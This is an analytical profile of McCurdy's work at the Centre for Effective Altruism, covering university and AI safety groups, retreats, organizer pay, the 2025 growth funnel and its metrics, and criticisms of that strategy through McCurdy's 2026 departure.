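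In 2026 Kairos announced $50 million in funding over two years from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Pathfinder had grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100. SPAR had received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. Kairos had also taken over a series of career workshops and started a residency for people in non-research roles. Its staff had grown from three in January to 12, and it planned to hire more people to start groups at top universities. It was already funding a search for student founders. *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* describes the search as combing LinkedIn, Reddit and other sites for candidates.

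Kairos counted about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after its programs, and believed it was mainly responsible for a large fraction of them. It based this partly on surveys before and after the programs and on how many of these people had been involved only with Kairos. The count is more informative than a satisfaction score, but it should be read with the same caution as CEA's figures, because the applicants were already looking for a way into the field. Kairos also looked only for people in safety jobs, so the count cannot settle the dispute about capabilities research. A commenter on the announcement asked how Kairos would keep the people it trained from helping AI companies move faster. An organizer of an AI safety group replied that training one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher would probably still be worthwhile, because safety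 was more neglected, and thought Kairos's actual ratio was much better. The commenter then asked whether an even split would speed up AI progress or slow it down if the current pace required nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher.

Kairos also estimated that its most promising participants now began contributing within five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it had first expected. If so, McCurdy's doubt about student groups looks weaker than it did in 2023. But the estimate covers only the most promising participants, which for Pathfinder might mean the top 30%.

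### McCurdy's guess about the next two years

McCurdy ended the 2023 essay with an "extremely rough guess" at what people might want to see in one to two years (mid-2024 to mid-2025). The top 5 to 15 universities for AI would have well-developed AI safety groups, with part-time or full-time staff, links to professors and graduate students, and a focus on training. These universities would also have EA groups that helped students compare causes and cared more about careful thinking than size. Something like UGAP would still be starting new EA groups.

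By October 2024 there were about 70 AI safety groups, up from almost none a few years earlier. That month Covarrubias posted early lessons from organizers of 13 of these groups, whose links with academics were weaker than McCurdy had hoped. The organizers found graduate students hard to attract and thought most large groups did too little to reach professors. Groups that had tried running their own research had mixed results at best, and the organizers generally preferred to send members to outside programs such as SPAR. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* later advised groups to prioritize graduate students and skilled researchers and to run selective training, which is close to what McCurdy had described.

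EA groups also survived, as McCurdy had hoped, and CEA was still supporting them in 2025. It is harder to tell whether they became better places to compare causes. The guess was partly a wish, and McCurdy's own department helped bring some of it about, so its partial success is weak evidence of McCurdy's skill at forecasting.

### Independent thinking, retreats and pay

McCurdy's claim that EA groups were better than AI safety groups at careful reasoning was soon challenged. In the summer of 2023, a student who had recently resigned as president of Columbia EA published *University EA Groups Need Fixing*. The student wrote that every highly engaged member they knew had settled on AI safety as the top priority, except a few who had arrived with a strong commitment to animal welfare or a background in biology.

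The author, a former organizer, recalled ending one introductory fellowship by asking the five participants to name the most pressing problem. One said climate change, two said global health and two said AI safety, though neither of those two had a background in AI. The author later thought the AI safety answers should have been a warning sign, but at the time had encouraged those two participants to apply for conferences and workshops and had not followed up with the other three. A group that favors such participants every semester will fill up with people who agree about AI, whether or not the arguments are good.

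The author thought retreats made the problem worse by disabling people's "epistemic immune system", because newcomers spend days hearing confident claims that they have no time to check and feel awkward disputing. The author had come home from one retreat convinced that AI safety came first, and months later felt duped. But the author later hosted a retreat for new members from four universities, and wrote that it had convinced none of them to take EA seriously. The author suspected that they were overestimating how much facilitators influence people.

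McCurdy replied on August 4 and agreed with much of this. They said CEA was "quite worried" about how students in university groups reasoned, and admitted that its application interviews did not always catch the problem. CEA also knowingly accepted some students who did not yet understand important arguments, as long as the students were aware that they didn't, because students are still learning.

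McCurdy called retreats "high-variance" and apologized to the author, who had attended one of CEA's summits, but defended retreats as a rare chance to think about large questions and meet others who had acted on the answers. They also strongly favored participants having other communities to return to. At the Boston panel, McCurdy said one of their retreats had led "possibly two" people to join Open Philanthropy who otherwise would not have. This supports the claim that retreats can affect careers, but it does not answer the author's objection, because people can adopt beliefs too quickly and still get good jobs.

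The author also thought student organizers should not be paid so much, saying that most came from wealthy families, that the money had not made the author take the role more seriously, and that no other club at Columbia paid its leaders. The author suggested paying only those in need, or cutting pay to perhaps $15 an hour. Most of this money did not come from CEA. When CEA ended its focus-university programs in 2022, it referred organizers who wanted pay to Open Philanthropy. McCurdy was sympathetic to paying according to need but said need was hard to track. McCurdy thought organizers should not expect pay by default, and said CEA was considering ending its own stipends while it collected data on whether they helped. Pathfinder, which covers group expenses, later moved toward the author's position, and in 2025 it offered personal stipends only to selected graduate students.

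McCurdy had warned organizers about some of these problems before the Columbia post, in *Some advice the CEA groups team gives to new university group organizers* (2022). McCurdy advised them to admit what they did not know, avoid hard selling and accept that some people would leave because they disagreed. McCurdy also advised them to spend more than a fifth of their time learning, except during the busy start of the semester. One reader thought organizers were already too humble and should make strong claims when they had good support for them. The experience described in the Columbia post suggests that such advice did not always change what groups did, although the person who wrote the post may never have seen it.

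In a talk posted in May 2024, McCurdy described three ways a university group can go wrong. An overly zealous group drives away skeptics and keeps people who question little. An overly open group treats every cause as equally good, which wastes organizers' time and misrepresents EA. An overly exclusionary group dismisses newcomers' ideas and becomes insular. Organizers find these faults hard to notice in their own groups, so McCurdy recommended getting outside opinions and writing down how the group's activities are supposed to lead to results. Her advice shows that she accepted that a badly run group could do net harm.

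The first commenter on the Columbia post felt similar pressure to hold particular beliefs and proposed that AI safety have its own movement. EA could then return to asking how to do the most good, without the answer increasingly being "AI". Another commenter objected that many people, themselves included, had come to AI safety through EA's principles and should not be pushed out of EA. McCurdy replied that they were "quite compelled" by many of the points in "Will's comment", probably the one proposing a separate movement. The reply came four months before Covarrubias wrote the plan for the spin-off and is the clearest public hint that McCurdy favored separation early, though McCurdy did not say which points were persuasive.

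### Top universities

In *My Lament to EA*, posted in May 2024, a former organizer who was leaving the movement listed CEA's focus on top universities among their bad experiences. McCurdy replied that they had also felt uncomfortable when they first heard about it, because they knew many brilliant people who had not attended one. They still endorsed the focus as a priority, though not the only one. Because a small team could support only a few groups intensively, McCurdy wanted that support to go where future influence was most concentrated. They acknowledged that top universities gave their students unfair advantages. They also believed that most people with extremely impactful careers would come from elsewhere, and said this was one reason CEA had built UGAP.

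These beliefs are compatible, because a few universities can have the highest share of future leaders while the thousands of others produce more in total. But the argument justifies extra support for top universities only while an additional dollar or hour does more good there than elsewhere. The organizer from Chile, who had since joined CEA's groups team, made this point in the same discussion, saying that returns at top universities diminish quickly because there are only so many good organizers, and that most of the team's effort went into programs open to any university. A skeptical reader asked how much of that effort went to top universities and how much to the open programs, the figure that would best test this claim.

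The former organizer replied to McCurdy that they understood the reasons for the policy, but it had felt as if CEA had "favorite kids". They added that others had written to them privately with similar feelings. Another commenter argued that CEA was accepting an unequal system and treating people as individual investments when it should be building a diverse community that could think better. A third suggested that if CEA had to rank universities, it should at least compare departments, since a less prestigious university can have a strong department. McCurdy had already responded to objections about fairness in general terms at the Boston panel. They compared community building to "triage", in which limited time has to go where it will do the most good, and said they did not necessarily love what this implied. That answers the complaint about unfairness if the predictions about influence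 are right, but McCurdy offered no data on how well a student's university predicts their impact.

### Organizers and ordinary members

In a later criticism, probably from 2025, a former participant felt misled on learning that CEA's programs had valued organizers above ordinary group members. McCurdy, who had been running the university program at the time, replied and confirmed that this had been the strategy. CEA still wanted the groups to go well, but it put its additional resources into organizers because it had seen evidence that much of the groups' impact came from them.

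McCurdy conceded that CEA had communicated this strategy poorly. Staff had explained it at organizer retreats and in parts of the support programs, but not consistently across the materials. McCurdy called this an oversight and denied any intent to deceive. The 2022 advice may be an example of the oversight, since it told organizers to focus on their most engaged members without mentioning that CEA might expect more from the organizers than from those members.

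By the time of the reply, CEA was putting less emphasis on organizers alone and more on "helping groups be great overall", though McCurdy still thought much of the value came from a small, highly engaged core that often included organizers. McCurdy did not describe the evidence behind the old strategy or say what had changed their mind. The reply is reliable about what CEA had been trying to do, since McCurdy ran the program and was admitting a fault. It also changes how to read UGAP's early results, because a group that recruited few members could still have counted as a success if its founder went on to an impactful career.

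## Head of Groups, Director of Community Growth and departure, 2023 to 2026

### Head of Groups and the pilot universities

In October 2023, Rob Gledhill stepped down as Head of Groups to run EV UK, part of Effective Ventures, the charity that CEA then legally belonged to. McCurdy succeeded Gledhill, and Joris Pijpers took over the university team. McCurdy was now responsible for city and national groups as well as more than 150 university groups, and for the department preparing the AI safety spin-off.

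In 2024 the university team resumed intensive support for a few top universities, which CEA had given up two years earlier. That July it started a fuller version of OSP for 15 organizers at Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge. In the fall CEA presented this as a pilot program and began looking for someone to lead it.

CEA aimed to have at least ten exceptional groups by June 2027, as good as Stanford's in 2020 or Cambridge's in 2021. Each year, each of these groups would have at least eight newly engaged people taking significant action because of EA, 50 students finishing an introductory fellowship, and 15 to 20 members attending EA conferences. Groups would also write down how to hand over to new leaders. CEA asked organizers not to optimize naively for these numbers. It acknowledged that some organizers had been too zealous in the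 past, but thought the groups were now "pretty far from that world".

Early signs were good. In September organizers rated the program 9.6, and almost every group had at least 20 fellowship signups. Li, McCurdy and colleagues later reported in *CEA is growing again* (2026) that 235 people finished fellowships at the pilot groups in 2025, up from 113 in 2024. If there were still ten groups, that is about 24 each, less than half the target. The number of highly engaged members rose from 36 to 84, or about eight per group. The target was also eight, but it was for new people who had taken significant action, while the 84 seem to include all highly engaged members.

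The university team had the equivalent of fewer than three full-time staff, so it canceled the winter retreat for organizers and the summer internship. CEA said both were fairly valuable, but that mentoring, grantmaking and the pilot program would do more to help organizers run better groups. It considered moving the retreat to the summer, which had worked well for the pilot universities. The regular OSP continued and reached 189 organizers in 34 countries in 2024.

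### "Rekindling the Fire"

McCurdy was also trying to persuade people that groups were still worth running. EA's reputation had suffered after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, because its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's best-known donors. As Head of Groups, McCurdy gave a talk, *Rekindling the Fire*, arguing that groups motivate people, give them somewhere to discuss ideas and help them act on their values. An organizer who does this for several people can have a larger effect than someone working alone.

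The talk relied on the 2022 EA Survey by the research organization Rethink Priorities and an unreleased survey by Open Philanthropy. According to McCurdy's slide, university groups received more mentions than any other community-building effort, and city and national groups were also in the top ten. The slide also gave a figure of 36.8%, probably the share of EA Survey respondents who credited a group with an important role in their involvement.

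Other surveys had similar results. In 2026 CEA's *Director of Community Growth*, a job advertisement, cited an Open Philanthropy survey of 217 people likely to have high-impact careers, who named EA groups as an important factor more often than books, podcasts or conferences. Almost a third of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey said a group had been important in getting them involved. These surveys are better evidence than a list of successful alumni, because respondents could have credited something else. But they covered people who had stayed in the movement or had promising careers, so they leave out people whom groups put off. A respondent who called a group important might also have ended up in the same job without it.

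McCurdy answered the objection that the EA brand was ruined by saying that only about 2% of people had heard of EA. That is a good answer about the general public but a weaker one about top universities, where students and employers are more likely to know about FTX. McCurdy accepted that the risk to an organizer's own reputation was worth considering. They answered the objection that organizing was bad for a career by naming former community builders who had gone on to prominent jobs, including Ajeya Cotra at Open Philanthropy and the journalist Kelsey Piper. In the talk's "anti-sell", McCurdy also warned that organizers often have no manager and find it hard to tell whether they are doing a good job.

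### The growth strategy

CEA had deliberately put off trying to grow the community in 2024, when it cut its spending by 24% and made more than 20 hires. In March 2025, its chief executive, Zachary Robinson, and chief of staff, Oscar Howie, announced a two-year strategy in *Stewardship* (Robinson and Howie, 2025), with growth as its "cornerstone". The strategy also included improving EA's brand, finding more funders and strengthening CEA itself.

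McCurdy led the work on growth and became Director of Community Growth that year, overseeing the Groups, Courses and Online teams. The Online team runs the EA Forum and the EA Newsletter. The new post roughly doubled the number of people under McCurdy, who had never led a project across several departments before. Kennan McClung later became interim Head of Groups, a role McCurdy found hard to let go of.

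The first task was to decide what to count. McCurdy felt overwhelmed by the number of possible measures, all of them flawed. Alex Dial, who worked with McCurdy, led the design of a "funnel" with six tiers, from people who have heard of EA to people who lead within it. CEA assigned people to tiers based on what they did during the year, and counted anyone in a higher tier in the lower ones too. It set no targets for the first and last tiers in 2025.

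| Tier | Example of who counts | 2024 | 2025 | Reported growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hearing of EA | – | – | – | – |
| 2. Exploring EA | Clicked a link in the EA Newsletter | 47,000 | 58,000 | 25% |
| 3. Actively involved | Finished an online course | 8,000 | 10,000 | 25% |
| 4. Committing to impact | Attended EA Global, CEA's main conference | 3,900 | 4,900 | 25% |
| 5. Actualizing impact | Held a high-impact job after recent contact with CEA | about 2,250 | about 2,700 | 20% |
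| 6. Leading within EA | – | – | – | – |

McCurdy also changed how CEA treated its goals. Some teams had followed an approach associated with Google, in which teams should meet about 80% of their goals, and meeting more means the goals were too easy. Other teams had no goals. McCurdy wanted a few targets that everyone understood were "must-hit". Program leads forecast what they could achieve in an ambitious but realistic year, and CEA combined their forecasts into targets of 7.5% to 10% growth per tier. It also set higher "stretch" goals for an outstanding year.

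Targets like these are prone to Goodhart's law, the problem that a measure stops being a good guide once people are trying to raise it. CEA responded with four principles, which form the acronym GROW. "Greater than Numbers" puts cost-effective impact ahead of targets. Under "Reach and Progress", staff are meant to help people become more involved as well as find new ones. "Out-of-the-Box Thinking" encourages experiments, and "Work Across (C)EA" makes growth a shared responsibility. CEA also tracked the quality of its programs and refused to lower their standards to meet a target.

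As an example of the first principle, Li and colleagues said that CEA had held back from marketing its board of job and training opportunities because it was not sure the service was ready. The number of heavy users still rose by 153%. CEA beat its targets easily, so staff did not have to choose between meeting them and protecting quality, which made 2025 a weak test of the principles. It may have felt like a harder test at the time, because halfway through the year McCurdy had to tell the team that it might miss its targets.

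### What grew in 2025

CEA reported growth of 20% to 25% in every tier it measured, after two years of moderate decline. Overlap between the tiers does not explain why their growth rates were so similar, because removing everyone who reached a higher tier still leaves growth of about 23% in tier 2 and 24% in tier 3. But some of the percentages for individual programs are wrong. Attendance at the regional EAGx conferences rose from 2,866 to 3,238, which is 13% rather than the reported 20%, and the rise from 36 to 84 highly engaged members at pilot groups is 133% rather than 233%.

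Much of tier 2's growth of 11,000 came from the website, where the number of visitors who viewed at least three pages rose by about 9,200. CEA redesigned the site that year, and a new layout can change how many pages people open without making them more interested in EA. CEA also had no names for most of these visitors, so it had to guess how many it had already counted elsewhere. The number of people logging in to the Forum rose by only 1%.

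The growth of EA Global is more convincing. Attendance rose from 2,294 to 2,943 with no change in the admissions bar, while satisfaction rose and the cost per person fell. CEA attributed most of the growth to moving its East Coast conference to New York and sending more emails, both plausible causes. It admitted that attending a conference doesn't mean someone has committed to anything, but it put attendees in tier 4 because the admissions bar selects for people who have.

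CEA's spending rose by only 0.4%, to $20.5 million, not counting programs it had just absorbed. Program costs fell by 7% in tier 3 and rose by 3% in tier 4, so CEA spent roughly a fifth to a quarter less per person in those tiers. Tier 2 costs rose by 24% without marketing, about as fast as the number of people, and by 59% with it. CEA argued that much of the marketing was meant to improve EA's reputation rather than attract people. The analysis left out the Community Building Grants, which pay for organizers. CEA guessed that including them would have reduced both the growth and the costs.

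McCurdy had used much of the Groups team's time to build the growth strategy, and admitted that "the Groups team suffered", an effect these figures do not show. McCurdy said this was very hard because they thought groups were so valuable, but they still endorsed the choice, since CEA would otherwise have had no growth model. Fellowship numbers from outside the pilot universities are consistent with this account. About 700 people finished fellowships in the groups CEA supported there in 2025, compared with 650 in 2024. UGAP's groups had reported almost 700 for 2022, though these were not the same groups.

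McCurdy accepted a similar loss in 2026, when CEA ended most of its non-financial support for recipients of Community Building Grants. McCurdy commented that this was the right direction but that "something real is being lost", and that the things one gives up in a real strategy should hurt to lose.

### Engagement and impact

Tier 5 comes closest to measuring impact. CEA used public LinkedIn data to count people who held a high-impact job and had engaged with its programs in the previous three calendar years. It lost access to the data in November 2025 and estimated the full year's growth from the earlier months. About 30% of the growth came from professionals who already had high-impact jobs when they first engaged with CEA, so its programs cannot have led them to those jobs. The rest had found new jobs after engaging with CEA, but Li and colleagues said they were not claiming that CEA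 caused all of these moves.

CEA also guessed that tier 5, the number of people in high-impact jobs, had grown by about 20% in 2024, even though engagement with most of its programs was falling. CEA attributes this to careers lagging behind engagement by a year or more. That is reasonable, but it makes the 2025 figure weak evidence about the growth strategy, whose effect on careers should appear later. There may also have been more of these jobs to fill, in which case the count would have risen whatever CEA did.

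It is hard to tell how much of the rise in engagement CEA caused. It ran more events, including nine EA Summits instead of three, and more people came. But it also supported more groups, and CEA counts a group's existing members once it starts supporting the group, even if nothing else changes. Some of the recovery had begun before the strategy was public. Robinson and Howie noted that all the pilot groups received more fellowship applications in fall 2024 than a year earlier, and that the Bay Area conference in early 2025 was the largest EA Global in the United States since 2022.

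Readers asked for figures covering a longer period. Vasco Grilo pointed out that growth of 25% would be less impressive if engagement often rose or fell by 10% to 20% in a year. An anonymous commenter on the strategy had already questioned CEA's record of measuring growth. In an October 2023 memo, CEA had estimated that the early, middle and late stages of the funnel had grown by 30%, 68% and 8% in a year, although Forum use and conference attendance were falling. Angelina Li, who worked with McCurdy on growth, replied that the estimates had been very uncertain and covered more than EA community building, and that CEA no longer used the method. In early 2026 CEA hired Rory Fenton to build up its evaluation work, with a top priority being to evaluate the effect on careers and donations.

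### Objections to growth

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, questioned the strategy two days after CEA published it. He thought growth could hurt morale by bringing in many people who knew little about EA and making longtime members feel that the movement was drifting away from them. He also thought that if FTX had done much of the damage, CEA should put more effort into governance, trust and an honest account of what went wrong. He added that some people might even see the focus on growth as a way to avoid facing past mistakes.

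McCurdy replied sympathetically that CEA wanted moderate growth over several years, including keeping existing members and helping them become more involved. They were "actively fighting" to rule out lower admission standards as a way to grow. McCurdy also pointed to a published review of lessons from Effective Ventures, without claiming that it was enough. They admitted that CEA might give growth too much priority because it was easier to work on than its other goals. Nanda concluded that the two probably disagreed little about what to do, and preferred CEA's phrase "sustainable momentum" to "growth".

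The 2025 results only partly support McCurdy's assurances. The admissions bar for EA Global stayed the same. But CEA counts each year separately, so a tier can grow even if many experienced members leave, as long as enough new people replace them. The published figures do not show whether CEA kept the people Nanda was worried about.

Another commenter, Chris Leong, saw a tension between growing and looking for people who share EA's principles, since there are fewer such people and a fast-growing movement has less time to teach newcomers. McCurdy replied that most people who would agree with EA had never heard of it, and cited a study suggesting that New York University students sympathetic to EA outnumbered those who were also familiar with it by more than five to one. This is a good reason to think there is room to grow, though agreeing with EA in a survey is much easier than acting on it.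 McCurdy also told group organizers not to change their plans because of the strategy, and warned that groups can defeat their own purpose by trying too hard to grow.

In May 2026 Harri Besceli, who had worked on CEA's groups team from 2016 to 2021 and had returned for a time as a grantmaker, made a much broader criticism. In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (hbesceli, 2026), Besceli argued that EA was dying as an open inquiry into how to do good, partly because of the focus on growth. In Besceli's view, a funnel leads people toward careers that its designers have already approved, attracts those who agree with the usual conclusions, and gives experienced members little reason to stay.

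Besceli's best evidence came from running the Community Building Grants from 2018 to 2021. CEA had judged the groups it funded largely by examples of members who got potentially impactful jobs. Besceli now considered this a mistake, because organizers advised members on careers while their own funding depended on what those members chose. The wider claim that EA was dying relied more on personal impressions and an online poll. One commenter cited the 2024 EA Survey, in which overall satisfaction was stable but older cohorts were less satisfied. Another pointed out that the survey came too early to show the effects of the growth strategy.

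McCurdy replied on June 8 that pursuing growth and not pursuing it both had real costs, and that reasonable people could disagree about the balance. McCurdy agreed that EA should remain a question, but wrote that "a question that never gets acted on doesn't help anyone". They considered measures useful for checking whether people were acting, despite the risk of Goodhart's law, and asked for evidence of where CEA's work was harming the community.

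This is a fair reply to the idea that EA should mainly be a discussion, but it does not address Besceli's point about incentives. Tier 5 counts people in jobs that CEA considers high-impact, much as the old grant reviews did. CEA also planned to make growth in significant contributions, such as career changes, its main aim from 2027. An organizer who knows this may still steer a student toward an approved job, despite the GROW principles. The risk is smaller if CEA does not tie a group's funding to the count, and McCurdy could have said whether it does.

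The departing lead of CEA's EA Forum team also had mixed feelings. In *Moving on from the EA Forum*, they were proud that the team had met all its growth goals for 2025, but they had expected to spend the year building the Forum's community instead. CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* set growth goals of 10% to 15% for 2026, below what CEA had just achieved, to leave time to prepare for faster growth from 2027.

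### Leaving CEA

McCurdy announced their departure in a forum post that was online by early September 2026. It was probably published no earlier than August, since it advertised McCurdy's old job, which CEA had begun advertising in the middle of that month. Most of the post was a reflection on the growth work. McCurdy had drafted this reflection earlier in the year and admitted that it was partly out of date.

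McCurdy gave general reasons for leaving. They wrote that, after thinking about where they most wanted to put their energy next, they had made the "bittersweet" decision to move on. They still loved EA, they said, and were proud of what CEA had built and excited about where it was heading. They did not mention the criticism of the growth strategy. They also did not name a next role, and none is public.

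CEA expanded the job for McCurdy's successor by adding the Events team, which runs EA Global, to Groups, Online and Courses. Its *Opportunities Board* listed September 14 as the application deadline. After McCurdy left, CEA's *Meet the team* no longer included them and listed no Director of Community Growth. Pijpers was chief of staff for community growth, and McClung was leading the Groups team.
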